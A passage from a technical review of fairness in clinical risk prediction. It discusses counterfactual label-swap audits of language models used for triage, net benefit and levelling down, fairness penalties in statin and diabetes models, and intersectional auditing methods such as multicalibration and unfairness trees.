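Another objection is that records cannot confirm the causal assumptions. Suppose half of widowed patients and half of married patients miss their appointments. Marital status may have no effect on anyone, or it may affect everyone, with half the patients attending only if married and the other half only if widowed. Both explanations fit the records equally well, and even an experiment that assigned marital status at random could not show which is true. Kusner and colleagues accept this and describe such causal models as conjectures. They suggest requiring approximate fairness under several competing causal models at once, which helps if at least one of them is roughly right. They also argue that anyone who says an average effect hides no unfairness to individuals is making a counterfactual claim too, without acknowledging it.

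Rosenblatt (2022) argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that any counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. If so, counterfactual fairness would rule out a breast cancer model that flags women at a higher rate than men, and the causal diagram would add little. The first claim assumes that the background factors are distributed equally across groups. This is plausible for sex but not for marital status, because healthier people may be more likely to marry.

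### Swapping labels in case descriptions

The simple version of the test is easy to run on a language model, because a researcher can change a few words in a case description and ask again. For *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 pairs of emergency cases from the same Boston hospital's records. The two cases in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and an invented first name. Five models rated each case from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

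| Model | Answer changed after the swap | Answer changed with name, age and gender removed | Changes that made the woman less urgent, per change that made the man less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |

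The middle column casts doubt on Young and Matthews's conclusion that all five models are sensitive to gender. Without name, age and gender, the two versions of a case should be practically the same text, yet three of the models changed their answers about as often as after the swap, or more often. The comparison is imperfect because missing ages may have made the answers less stable, but much of what the first column measures for these three models is probably inconsistency. The study repeated identical cases only with Gemini, which changed 2 of 499 answers.

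The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random changes should favour women and men equally. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in about 8% of pairs and the man in about 4%. For chest pain, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. DeepSeek would still pass a calibration check, because at each level of urgency the hospital had admitted women and men at rates within 1.3 percentage points of each other.

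EQUITRIAGE did not swap race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) did, giving 17 models up to 56 pain cases with patients of four races and both sexes. Some versions stated race and sex, while others suggested them through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. On the 50 cases written by clinicians, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a scale of 0 to 10. The results for opioids were less precise and do not rule out gaps of several percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. For the same white man, the share of answers that recommended the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

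Other tests have found more differences between groups. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. Inconsistency alone would not produce this one-sided pattern. The pain study used different models and covered a narrower question, so both sets of results can be right.

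In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a race and sex to 150 medical exam questions and found that six models changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers, or 20.3%. But their program also made the patient 45 years old whenever it found no age in the question, even in one about a newborn, so the added age may have caused some of the changes.

Fewer tests vary age. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage that used patients' outcomes to identify harmful changes in priority. It found such changes when it varied age, homelessness or psychiatric history, but not race, language or insurance. Nobody seems to have published a test that varies only marital status, although one would be easy to build. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) already defines categories for single, married, divorced and widowed patients.

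Most of the models in these tests are smaller or older than the leading ones of late 2026, so a hospital would have to repeat the tests on the model it uses. It should also ask each question several times without changing anything, to learn how often the answer varies.

An unchanged answer is good evidence that the changed words made no difference in that prompt, but it does not show that the answer was right or that the rest of the description was fair. In a pilot for the pain study, the case included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models repeated it every time, whatever the patient's race. If a nurse had written down a lower number for a Black patient, both models would have copied it and passed the test. The widow's record has the same problem, because changing "widowed" to "married" does not add the two check-ups she missed.

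## Equal performance or greatest benefit

The definitions so far compare how a model treats groups or individuals, and a model can satisfy any of them without helping patients much. A hospital could instead measure how much each group benefits from the model, compared with not using it, and try to make that benefit as large as possible for each group. This aim often conflicts with equal performance, because the easiest way to close a gap between two groups may be to make the model perform worse for one of them.

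### Net benefit

Net benefit puts correct flags and false alarms on one scale. With the benefit $B$ and harm $H$ that determine the threshold, the total gain over treating nobody among $N$ patients is $B \times TP - H \times FP$. Dividing by $N$ and by $B$ gives the gain per patient, measured in true positives. Since $H/B$ equals $t/(1-t)$ at the right threshold $t$,

$$NB = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{t}{1-t}\times\frac{FP}{N}.$$

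Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. A perfect model has a net benefit equal to the base rate, which is the highest possible value. Researchers often plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, a method called decision curve analysis.

Suppose treatment in the two-group example is worthwhile above a risk of 20%. One false alarm then does a quarter as much harm as one true positive does good. The net benefit is (120 − 80/4)/1,000 = 0.10 for Group A and (240 − 160/4)/1,000 = 0.20 for Group B. The table shows how these figures change when the hospital enforces equality in the ways described earlier.

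| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A's sensitivity raised to 80% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| B's sensitivity lowered to 60% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Equalized odds | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| B's flagging rate cut to 20% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

None of the changes makes either group better off. Raising Group A's sensitivity finds 40 more ill people, but it means treating patients with a 10% risk, half the level at which treatment is worthwhile. Someone who thinks finding those 40 people justifies 360 extra false alarms is arguing for a threshold below 10%, and that argument also applies to low-risk patients in Group B.

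### Levelling down

In the bottom row, the two groups have the same net benefit, and the only effect of the change is that the model misses 120 more ill people in Group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, which means making a model equal by making it worse for the better-served group without helping the other. They trace it to the way most fairness methods work, which is to look for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality. If predictions for one group are hard to improve, a method can reach equality by making predictions for the other group worse.

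Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that benefit nobody. If the two groups compete for 600 nurse visits and a visit goes to a patient in Group A instead of one in Group B, the Group A patient benefits, and the hospital has to judge whether the transfer is fair. Levelling down makes one group worse off without helping the other. In medicine, lower sensitivity means that more sick people go undiagnosed, and they argue that inflicting this harm to equalize a statistic shows a lack of equal concern for the patients harmed.

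One argument for requiring equal performance is that it gives developers a reason to improve the model for the group it serves badly, but theoretical work casts some doubt on this. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) uses an economic model in which two groups of patients differ only in how much it costs to make predictions for them more accurate. Doctors in the model care about their patients but also earn money by using AI. Requiring equal accuracy can harm the disadvantaged group because it distorts doctors' decisions about when to use AI. The paper also cites work by Fu and colleagues in which firms respond to a parity rule by investing less in learning, which can leave everyone worse off. These theoretical results depend on how the models assume doctors and firms behave, so they show only that the rule could backfire.

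### Helping the worst-off group first

Another rule is to choose the model that gives the worst-off group the best result, whatever happens to the gap:

$$\max_{m}\ \min_{g}\ NB_g(m),$$

where $m$ is a model and $g$ a group. In the example the lowest figure is never above 0.10, so the original model, the one with B's sensitivity lowered and the one with B's flagging rate cut all tie. The rule therefore doesn't exclude levelling down unless it has a tie-breaker, such as choosing the option that is best for the next group.

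It also requires someone to decide which group is worst off. Group A has lower sensitivity and net benefit, but Group B has more illness and more false alarms. Measures based on the lowest sensitivity in any group may suit this approach, but Matos and colleagues advise evaluating them carefully.

A related rule minimizes the largest regret, meaning how far a group falls short of the best result it could have had. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) uses American census data to show how this can go wrong. In North Dakota, knowing people's education reduced prediction error about three times as much for women as for men. The rule gave women 58% of the improvement they could have had and made predictions for men worse than the baseline, because women's possible shortfall was much larger in absolute terms. The paper proposes giving each group the same share of its own possible improvement.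 That would protect the men, but it ignores how much a given improvement matters to each group. The conflict probably arises because one simple formula has to serve both groups, so letting the formula differ by sex could avoid it.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which set a floor for every group, such as a sensitivity of at least 70%. *OxEnsemble* (2025), a paper on medical imaging with little data, describes floors as often more suitable than parity for medicine. A floor gives the hospital no reason to make the model worse for Group B, but it can still do harm if the hospital meets it without better information. To reach 70% in Group A, the hospital in the example would have to flag 200 low-risk patients at random, which would lower the group's net benefit from 0.10 to 0.075. A floor therefore works better as a condition for putting a model into use than as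 an instruction to adjust one that falls short.

### What fairness penalties did to real models

Developers can build a criterion into training by making the model minimize

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda R,$$

where $R$ measures how far the scores are from satisfying the criterion and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tried this on 25 combinations of dataset, outcome and protected attribute. The records came from 198,644 patients at Stanford, 8.1 million people in an insurance database and 26,170 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III. The outcomes included death, long stays and readmission within 30 days, and the attributes were race and ethnicity, sex and age. There were six penalties, because demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds each had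 one version that compared the groups' average scores and one that compared the whole distribution.

The penalties usually brought the models closer to the criterion, but in one case the heaviest penalty for unequal opportunity between women and men left the model further from equal opportunity than before. The penalties also almost always reduced performance within groups. With few exceptions, heavier penalties for violating equalized odds or equal opportunity steadily lowered the AUROC of every group, including those with the poorest predictions to begin with.

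The original models were fairly well calibrated, but calibration within groups generally worsened as the penalties for equalized odds or equal opportunity grew. Penalties for demographic parity often worsened it only slightly, but sometimes just as much. Both types of penalty could create differences in calibration between groups, and the size of these differences seemed unrelated to how much calibration had worsened within the groups.

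In one exception to these losses, a fairly heavy penalty for demographic parity raised the AUROC of the Stanford readmission model for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. Without the penalty, the AUROC was 0.71 for white patients and 0.77 to 0.80 for the other groups. The penalty may have stopped the model from relying on patterns that did not hold for a small group. But the test data contained only about 45 readmissions of Black patients, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. Pfohl and colleagues also acknowledge that imposing a criterion as a strict constraint might reduce performance less than using a penalty does.

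### Statins and the pooled cohort equations

The loss matters most where a guideline recommends action at a particular score. Before PREVENT, American doctors estimated the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke with the pooled cohort equations, four formulas for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. The guideline advised considering a statin when the risk was above 7.5% and a high-intensity statin when it was above 20%.

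Researchers refitted these equations on 25,619 people in three ways: with no fairness requirement, with the scores recalibrated for each group afterwards, and with a penalty for unequal error rates. The penalty lowered the AUROC only from 0.827 to 0.822, but it distorted the scores. With the penalty, people with a score of 7.5% had a real risk of about 4%, and those with a score of 20% had one of about 44%. Without it, the real risks were about 6% and 19%. A doctor who followed the guideline with the penalized model would therefore start treatment too early and intensify it much too late.

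Recalibration brought the scores closer to the real risk in every group at the 7.5% threshold, but it widened the differences between groups in missed cases. At the 20% threshold, it made some groups' scores less accurate, probably because few people in the recalibration sample had a risk that high. Recalibrating each group is therefore worthwhile only when enough of its patients have a risk near the threshold.

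In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared more methods on the insurance records of 5.8 million people aged 40 to 75. They trained one ordinary model on everyone, separate models for each group, models with penalties for unequal performance, and models trained with extra weight on whichever group had the worst predictions. They assumed that a statin prevents 27.5% of heart attacks and strokes at every level of risk, and measured net benefit at risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%.

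After thresholds were adjusted to correct for calibration errors, no method gave any group more net benefit than the ordinary model. This held for groups defined by race, sex, diabetes, kidney disease and rheumatoid arthritis. Giving extra weight to the worst-served group generally did not improve the AUROC of any group and often lowered it substantially.

Some methods looked better than the ordinary model before the thresholds were adjusted. The ordinary model slightly overestimated risk, and a light penalty for unequal error rates happened to correct this. Heavy penalties pushed everyone's score towards the average, which underestimated risk for high-risk patients and overestimated it for low-risk patients. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the lost benefit, but error rates then differed between groups about as much as in the ordinary model, or more.

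If its assumptions hold, the study is good evidence against using these methods to choose who gets a statin. It assumes that the records capture heart attacks and strokes equally well in every group and that anyone who needs a statin can get one. About 82% of the patients had incomplete follow-up, for example because they left the insurer or started a statin before ten years had passed. The results therefore depend on statistical weighting that uses the patients with complete follow-up to represent the rest.

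Later experiments have had more success. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) offers twelve methods that change the training data, the training itself or the finished predictions. On artificial data with a known fault, such as very few patients from one group, methods designed for that fault generally narrowed the gap. When the methods were used to predict strokes within two years from real records of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, some combinations improved both fairness and accuracy, while others did nothing or made things worse. A method that repairs a particular fault can help only if the data have that fault, and developers seldom know which faults real records have.

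The methods that narrowed gaps in chest X-ray models with little loss of AUROC are also encouraging. But AUROC can hold steady while the scores become badly wrong, as happened with the refitted heart-risk equations. In their own comparison of methods for predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV, Al Noman and colleagues found that the conclusions could depend strongly on the chosen metric and on how finely they divided the patients.

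### Comparing benefit between groups

Net benefit is a good way to compare two models in the same group, but it is misleading for comparing two groups. If a hospital treats nobody, net benefit is zero in every group, even though the group with more illness suffers more. In the example, Group B's 0.20 looks twice as good as Group A's 0.10, partly because Group B has more ill people to find.

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, correct this by putting the illness back into the formula. Their subgroup net benefit is

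$$sNB = 1 - p + \lambda \times NB,$$

where $p$ is the group's base rate. Here $\lambda$ is the share of the harm of illness that treatment removes, from 0 for a useless treatment to 1 for a complete cure. (It has nothing to do with the $\lambda$ in the training penalty.) A group scores 1 if nobody in it suffers from the outcome, and 0 if everybody has it and nobody gets treatment.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
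|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Original model, half-effective treatment | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Original model, fully effective treatment | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B's flagging rate cut to 20%, fully effective treatment | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

By this measure, the original model's larger benefit for Group B narrows an existing health gap, and closes it if treatment is fully effective. Cutting Group B's flagging rate made ordinary net benefit equal, but it leaves the gap as wide as it was with no treatment.

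Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues point out that if capacity is unlimited, a health system can use whichever model benefits each group most. This maximizes both the total benefit and the benefit to the worst-off group.

### Diabetes and lung cancer in UK Biobank

They tested the measure on UK Biobank, a large British study of volunteers. The first model predicted which of 477,558 people would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that those with a risk above 15% could join a diet and exercise programme. They set $\lambda$ at 0.58 because such a programme had reduced new cases by 58%. The figures below are per 10,000 people, and one unit is the value of staying healthy instead of having untreated diabetes.

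| Ethnicity | No treatment | Model that includes ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The model helped every group, and it helped Asian participants most because they had the highest risk of diabetes. The gap between white and Asian participants narrowed by 48 units (95% interval 32 to 66).

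A second model, without ethnicity, underestimated the risk of Asian participants and missed more of those who went on to develop diabetes. Its benefit to them was 32 units lower (16 to 49), so leaving out ethnicity removed more than half of the group's gain. This result is compatible with the finding of Coots and colleagues that including race usually adds little. Asian participants made up only 2.1% of the sample, so a loss of 32 units for them lowers the average for the whole population by less than one.

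They also simulated a policy that put a random 5% of people in the programme. This policy satisfies demographic parity in principle and narrowed the gap between white and Asian participants, but it left both groups worse off than having no programme. Levelling down can therefore occur even when the measure is patients' health.

The second test covered lung cancer screening for 480,488 people, with a risk threshold of 1.5% for a scan. The estimated reduction in lung cancer deaths, $\lambda$, was set at 0.20. Without screening, the least deprived fifth scored 9,975 and the most deprived fifth 9,933. Screening guided by the model added 5.0 units for the most deprived fifth and at most 2.1 for any other, so the gap between the most and least deprived shrank from 42 to 38. Including deprivation as a predictor made no meaningful difference.

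Without a limit, the model flagged just under 5% of people for a scan. The researchers then limited scans to 3% or 1% of people and tried separate thresholds for the most deprived fifth and everyone else. They kept only the pairs of thresholds for which no other pair gave better results both for the most deprived fifth and overall. Under the 3% limit, results across these pairs varied by 4.2 units for the most deprived fifth and by 0.8 units overall. Under the 1% limit, they varied by 2.8 and 0.7 units.

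Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues call the differences in overall benefit very small, but giving priority to the most deprived cost other people an average of 0.8 units of benefit. That is a good part of the one or two units that most of them had gained from screening without any limit. The authors suggest that a health system could ease this trade-off by paying for more scans.

### Whose harms and whose threshold

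Net benefit depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case, which the data can't show. In the example, if one missed case is as bad as 19 false alarms, the threshold is 5%, and treating everyone is better for both groups than using the model. Clinicians disagree widely about such weights, as they did over ovarian tumours. A model's developers usually choose the weight, although patients live with the consequences. Patients who have had bad experiences with doctors may give more weight to an unnecessary procedure. Publishing results for a range of thresholds at least lets other people apply their own weights.

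A single threshold may also be wrong for some groups even if everyone agrees about harm. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that net benefit is measured in true positives, and a true positive is worth more in a group for which treatment works better. Adding the net benefits of two such groups therefore mixes different units, like adding dollars to euros.

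Wang and colleagues use the example of SCORE2, a European heart-risk model, at a threshold of 3%. Compared with treating everyone, using the model was worse for men by 16 true positives per 10,000 people and better for women by 34, a gain of 9 overall if there are equal numbers of each. In one meta-analysis, cholesterol-lowering drugs prevented 28% of major events in men and 15% in women, so a true positive was worth 1.87 times as much in men. The model would be worse overall than treating everyone if that ratio were above 2.16, for instance if the drugs prevented only 12% of events in women. They chose the 3% threshold to illustrate the problem and do not offer the result as clinical advice.

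If the estimates for men and women were right and side effects were equally bad for both, a 3% threshold for men would correspond to about 5.5% for women, so equal concern for patients would require different thresholds. The subgroup formula allows this by letting each group have its own threshold and $\lambda$. However, it still gives staying healthy the same value in every group, so lung cancer at 45 counts the same as lung cancer at 69. Wang and colleagues also cite a warning by Vickers and others that separate conclusions for subgroups need compelling evidence, because subgroup data are often limited. That is a good reason to set a different threshold only when trials support it, but a weaker reason not to examine each group's results.

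### Inequalities that remain

Maximizing benefit still requires accurate records. In the earlier example of missed diagnoses, with a fully effective treatment and a 20% threshold, the subgroup net benefit calculated from the records is 0.90 for each group, but the true figure for Group B is 0.81.

A model can help every group but help some less than others. Matos and colleagues consider this a possible problem even if the model improves on earlier practice, because models tend to perform worse as patients and treatments change, and the groups that benefited least may be the first to lose that benefit. A hospital that accepts unequal benefit at the start should therefore keep measuring how much each group benefits.

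A model that helps the worst-off group most may still leave most of an inequality in place. In UK Biobank, the gap in diabetes between white and Asian participants fell from 421 units before the model to 373 after it. Even a perfect model would leave a gap of about 177 units, because the programme prevents only 58% of cases. Pfohl and colleagues argue that when structural disadvantages cause groups to differ in how much disease they have, the right response is to study the causes and find out which interventions would change them.

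## Checking several attributes and their combinations

The comparisons so far mostly divided patients by one attribute at a time. But a model that serves each race, sex, age group and marital status well on average can still fail patients who share a particular combination, such as widowed Black women over 78. Researchers call groups defined by such combinations intersectional, after a term the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced in 1989. One of her examples was a lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The court refused to consider race and sex together, and it found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women, although those women were white.

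The same thing can happen with a risk model. In this invented clinic, 1,500 patients are ill, and each cell shows how many of them the model flags.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 390 of 600 (65%) | 450 of 600 (75%) | 840 of 1,200 (70%) |
| Black | 170 of 200 (85%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| Both races | 560 of 800 (70%) | 490 of 700 (70%) | 1,050 of 1,500 (70%) |

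The model satisfies equal opportunity by sex and by race, but it misses 60 of the 100 ill Black women. At a sensitivity of 70%, it would miss only 30. For the totals by sex and race to balance, it must identify 30 more ill Black men and 30 more ill white women than it would at 70%, and 30 fewer ill white men. Missing 30 more people lowers sensitivity by only five percentage points among the 600 ill white men but by 30 points among Black women, so a small group can do very badly without any visible effect on the totals.

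This also happens in real models. *KAISEN* cites the chest X-ray study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, which found the highest rates of missed disease among patients who belonged to several disadvantaged groups, even when the overall AUROC was above 0.90.

### Auditing a large family of groups

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) named the problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result. Since no imperfect model can pass a check on every conceivable group, they choose a large family of groups that have a simple description, such as every combination of the recorded attributes, and require the model to treat all of them nearly alike. Applied to sensitivity, the condition is

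$$w_g \times |\text{sensitivity}_g - \text{sensitivity}_{\text{all}}| \le \gamma \quad \text{for every group } g \text{ in the family},$$

where $w_g$ is the group's share of all ill patients and $\gamma$ is the tolerance.

The weight $w_g$ keeps tiny groups, whose rates are hard to estimate, from dominating the audit. But it also means that a severe failure in a small group can count the same as a mild one in a large group. In the table, the violation is 100/1,500 × 0.30 = 0.02 for Black women and 600/1,500 × 0.05 = 0.02 for white men. A hospital using this condition would also need to check the unweighted gaps.

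Ten yes-or-no attributes can define 59,049 groups, since each group can require a yes, require a no or ignore each attribute. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst group is as hard as a learning problem for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. In practice, they use an ordinary learning algorithm as an auditor, which tries to predict from the attributes alone which ill patients the model will miss. If it succeeds, the pattern it found describes a badly served group. To train a fairer model, they alternate between the auditor, which finds the worst group, and a learner, which adjusts the model to reduce the fairness violation for that group.

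### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) apply a similar idea to calibration in *Multicalibration*. The model's scores must be accurate, to within a tolerance $\alpha$, at every score level in every group on a list, and the groups may overlap:

$$\left|E[Y - S \mid \text{group } g,\ \text{score near } s]\right| \le \alpha.$$

An algorithm can correct an existing model to meet this condition without retraining it:

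1. Sort the scores into bands, such as 0–10% and 10–20%.
2. For every group on the list and every band, compare the average score with the share of patients who had the outcome.
3. If the two differ by more than $\alpha$ in any group and band with enough patients, add the difference to those patients' scores.
4. Repeat, because correcting the scores of women also changes the average score of Black patients, and stop when no difference exceeds $\alpha$.

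The process must end because each correction lowers the model's mean squared error, which starts at 1 at most and cannot fall below 0. If the scores of a share $w$ of all patients are too low by $d$ on average, adding $d$ to them lowers the error by $wd^2$. With a tolerance of five percentage points and no correction for fewer than 1% of patients, there can be at most 1/(0.01 × 0.05²) = 40,000 corrections, and in practice there are usually far fewer. Because each correction lowers the overall error, there is no trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the data used for the correction. On new patients, the scores can get worse if the algorithm has corrected a chance fluctuation in a small group.

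Multicalibration ensures calibration only for the groups specified in advance. Suppose a score of 20% is right on average for women, men, Black patients and white patients. An algorithm that checks only those four groups will leave the score unchanged, even if Black women with that score have an actual risk of 10%. Multicalibration also doesn't equalize sensitivity, so the conflict between calibration and equal error rates remains.

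### Heart disease, fractures and hospital admission

In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of correction on two widely used scores. The pooled cohort equations predict the risk of heart attack and stroke, and FRAX predicts the risk of bone fractures. According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, they used records from the Israeli health organisation Clalit, covering 1,021,041 people for the first score and 1,116,324 for the second. They defined groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

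In results the team first presented in 2019, the correction reduced the variance in calibration between groups by 98.8% for the heart score and 95.7% for the fracture score. After the correction, the ratio between observed and predicted outcomes (ideally 1) was between 0.97 and 1.07 for the middle 60% of groups for the heart score, and between 0.95 and 1.03 for the fracture score. AUROC rose very slightly for both.

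These results are impressive for a correction that needs no new model. However, the smallest group in the study had 5,000 people, so the results don't show how well the method works for much smaller groups. The team tested the corrected scores on people whose data weren't used to make the correction, but these people came from the same organisation. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) warn that medical models often perform worse when the data change with place or time.

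Early in the pandemic, researchers used multicalibration for a different purpose. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* describes how they adjusted a baseline model to match published death rates by age and sex, because they had no records of individual patients with COVID-19. They had also planned to match death rates for people with other illnesses, but dropped the idea because of doubts about the quality of the published Chinese data.

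Researchers in Boston later tested whether combinations of attributes need separate attention by comparing corrections for race and gender separately with corrections for every combination of the two. They predicted which emergency patients each hospital would admit, using 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess and 22,222 to Boston Children's Hospital.

| Reduction in average calibration error across combined groups | Separate attributes | Combinations |
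|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess | 10.6% | 21.2% |
| Boston Children's | 22.7% | 27.2% |

AUROC changed by no more than about 0.01. A different method trained the model to reduce the highest rate of missed admissions in any group. It lowered missed admissions in the combined groups by 11% at Beth Israel Deaconess and 6.4% at Boston Children's. This is good evidence that correcting one attribute at a time leaves errors uncorrected, at least for race and gender.

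The label the models predicted is a reason for caution, though, because it records whether doctors admitted a patient, not whether the patient needed to be admitted. If some of the racial gap in admissions at Beth Israel Deaconess is unjustified, calibrating the scores in every group makes them reproduce that gap more precisely.

### What 120 groups do to the numbers

Five ethnicities, two sexes, three marital statuses and four age bands make 120 combinations. The Boston intensive-care data that Meng and colleagues audited include 43,005 stays and 3,188 deaths, so the average combination would have 358 stays and about 27 deaths. Many would have far fewer. Each ethnicity has 24 combinations of sex, marital status and age, so the 104 deaths among Asian patients average about four per combination, and the 80 among Hispanic patients average about three.

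Suppose a model flags 80% of the patients who die, whichever group they belong to. In a group with 27 deaths, the 95% interval for its measured sensitivity runs from about 65% to 95%. In a group with four deaths, it will flag two or fewer about 18% of the time. Real audits have even fewer deaths to test on, because developers use most of the records to train the model. If they keep a fifth for testing, the average combination of attributes has about five deaths in the test data.

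Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 120 groups at the usual 5% level, about six will look unfair even if the model treats all of them alike. The standard remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, but this makes real problems harder to detect. In a group with 27 deaths, measured sensitivity would have to differ from 80% by about 27 percentage points to count as evidence, compared with 15 without the correction.

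Audits get better at detecting gaps between groups as samples grow, but only slowly. In simulations for *KAISEN*, an audit detected a real gap of five percentage points 9% of the time with 500 patients per group and 73% of the time with 8,000 per group.

*Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) estimates performance in small groups with a statistical model instead of relying only on each group's own counts. Its estimates were more accurate and less variable than the usual ones, both on partly simulated data and in predictions of hospital readmission. However, such methods may hide a problem that affects only one small group.

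A hospital could reasonably choose a few combinations in advance, for clinical or historical reasons, and test only those. This limits false alarms, but it will miss a badly served group that nobody thought of.

### Searching for badly served groups

Neher and Wolfson developed a method that looks for such groups without a list. Their "unfairness tree" divides patients step by step, like a flowchart, wherever a model's errors differ most. For each characteristic $j$, such as age, it calculates

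$$T_j = \max_z \left| \frac{\sum_i Y_i\,\mathbf{1}[Z_{ij}\le z]}{\sum_i Y_i} - \frac{\sum_i S_i\,\mathbf{1}[Z_{ij}\le z]}{\sum_i S_i} \right|,$$

where $Y_i$ is patient $i$'s outcome, $S_i$ the score and $Z_{ij}$ the patient's value for the characteristic. The first fraction is the share of all outcomes that occurred in patients with values up to $z$, and the second is the share that the model predicted for them. If people under 60 account for 20% of deaths but 30% of predicted deaths, $T_j$ for age is at least 0.10.

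The program then shuffles the pairs of outcomes and scores among patients 500 times to see how large a $T_j$ arises by chance. If any characteristic has a larger $T_j$ than chance would plausibly produce, after a correction for the number of characteristics, the program splits the patients by the characteristic with the strongest evidence, at the value where the difference is clearest. It repeats the process within each group until no characteristic passes the test or it has made five levels of splits.

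When the simulated model had no fault, the program made a split in 4.8% of datasets with 1,000 patients, close to the intended 5%. When the scores were badly wrong for some groups, it made a split in 94% of datasets of that size. When the errors were small, it identified the characteristics responsible only about 6% of the time. It was generally better at finding single characteristics than combinations.

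The method would probably miss the disparity affecting Black women in the invented clinic. It tests one characteristic at a time, and a version that compared sensitivity would find no difference by race or by sex, so it would stop before testing the two together. The simulations with unfair scores don't test this case, because each characteristic in them had some effect of its own. An auditor could avoid the problem by adding "race and sex combined" to the list of characteristics.

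Neher and Wolfson applied the method to six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 30,510 patients from a trial in the early 1990s. The models looked similar overall, with AUROCs between about 0.78 and 0.82 and generally good calibration. But one of the more detailed models substantially underestimated risk for 5,013 patients outside the United States who had longer times to treatment and no earlier cardiovascular disease. It overestimated risk for 5,993 American patients with less severe signs. Across the models, the groups with different performance were often defined by age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure.

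A search like this tends to overestimate the errors in the groups it finds, because it picks the groups whose errors happen to look largest. Neher and Wolfson therefore set aside a fifth of the patients and rechecked the groups on them. Many of the patterns appeared again, especially after they dropped groups with fewer than 50 patients. They describe the results as exploratory and point out that a difference in performance is not necessarily unfair. The American patients, for example, are not obviously a disadvantaged group, but the error is still worth correcting.

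### Fifteen attributes and sixteen diseases

*KAISEN* examines when a fairness audit can be trusted by running one on simulated patients with built-in disparities. It simulates 12,000 patients for each of 16 prediction tasks, including diabetes, sepsis and death in hospital, and compares groups by 15 attributes. These include race, sex, age, income and housing, but not marital status. The models are not given any of the 15 attributes.

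The gap below is the largest difference between any two groups in either sensitivity or false positive rate, averaged over the 16 tasks. The next column gives the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect, given the number of ill patients in the smallest group.

| Attribute | Gap, in points | Smallest detectable gap, in points | Tasks with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood deprivation | 54 | 67 | 16 of 16 |
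| Income | 51 | 52 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Housing | 17 | 21 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 | 15 | 0 of 16 |
| Race and insurance combined | 70 | 102 | Not tested |
| Income and race combined | 64 | 298 | Not tested |

The order of the attributes reflects how the researchers built the simulation, so it is weak evidence about real patients. Comparing the columns is more useful. Race had a larger gap than housing but reached significance less often, because the smallest racial group had only about nine ill patients. The audit found no significant gap by age, but it could easily have missed one of 20 points. The detection limits are only a rough guide, since several attributes with smaller gaps were significant in every task.

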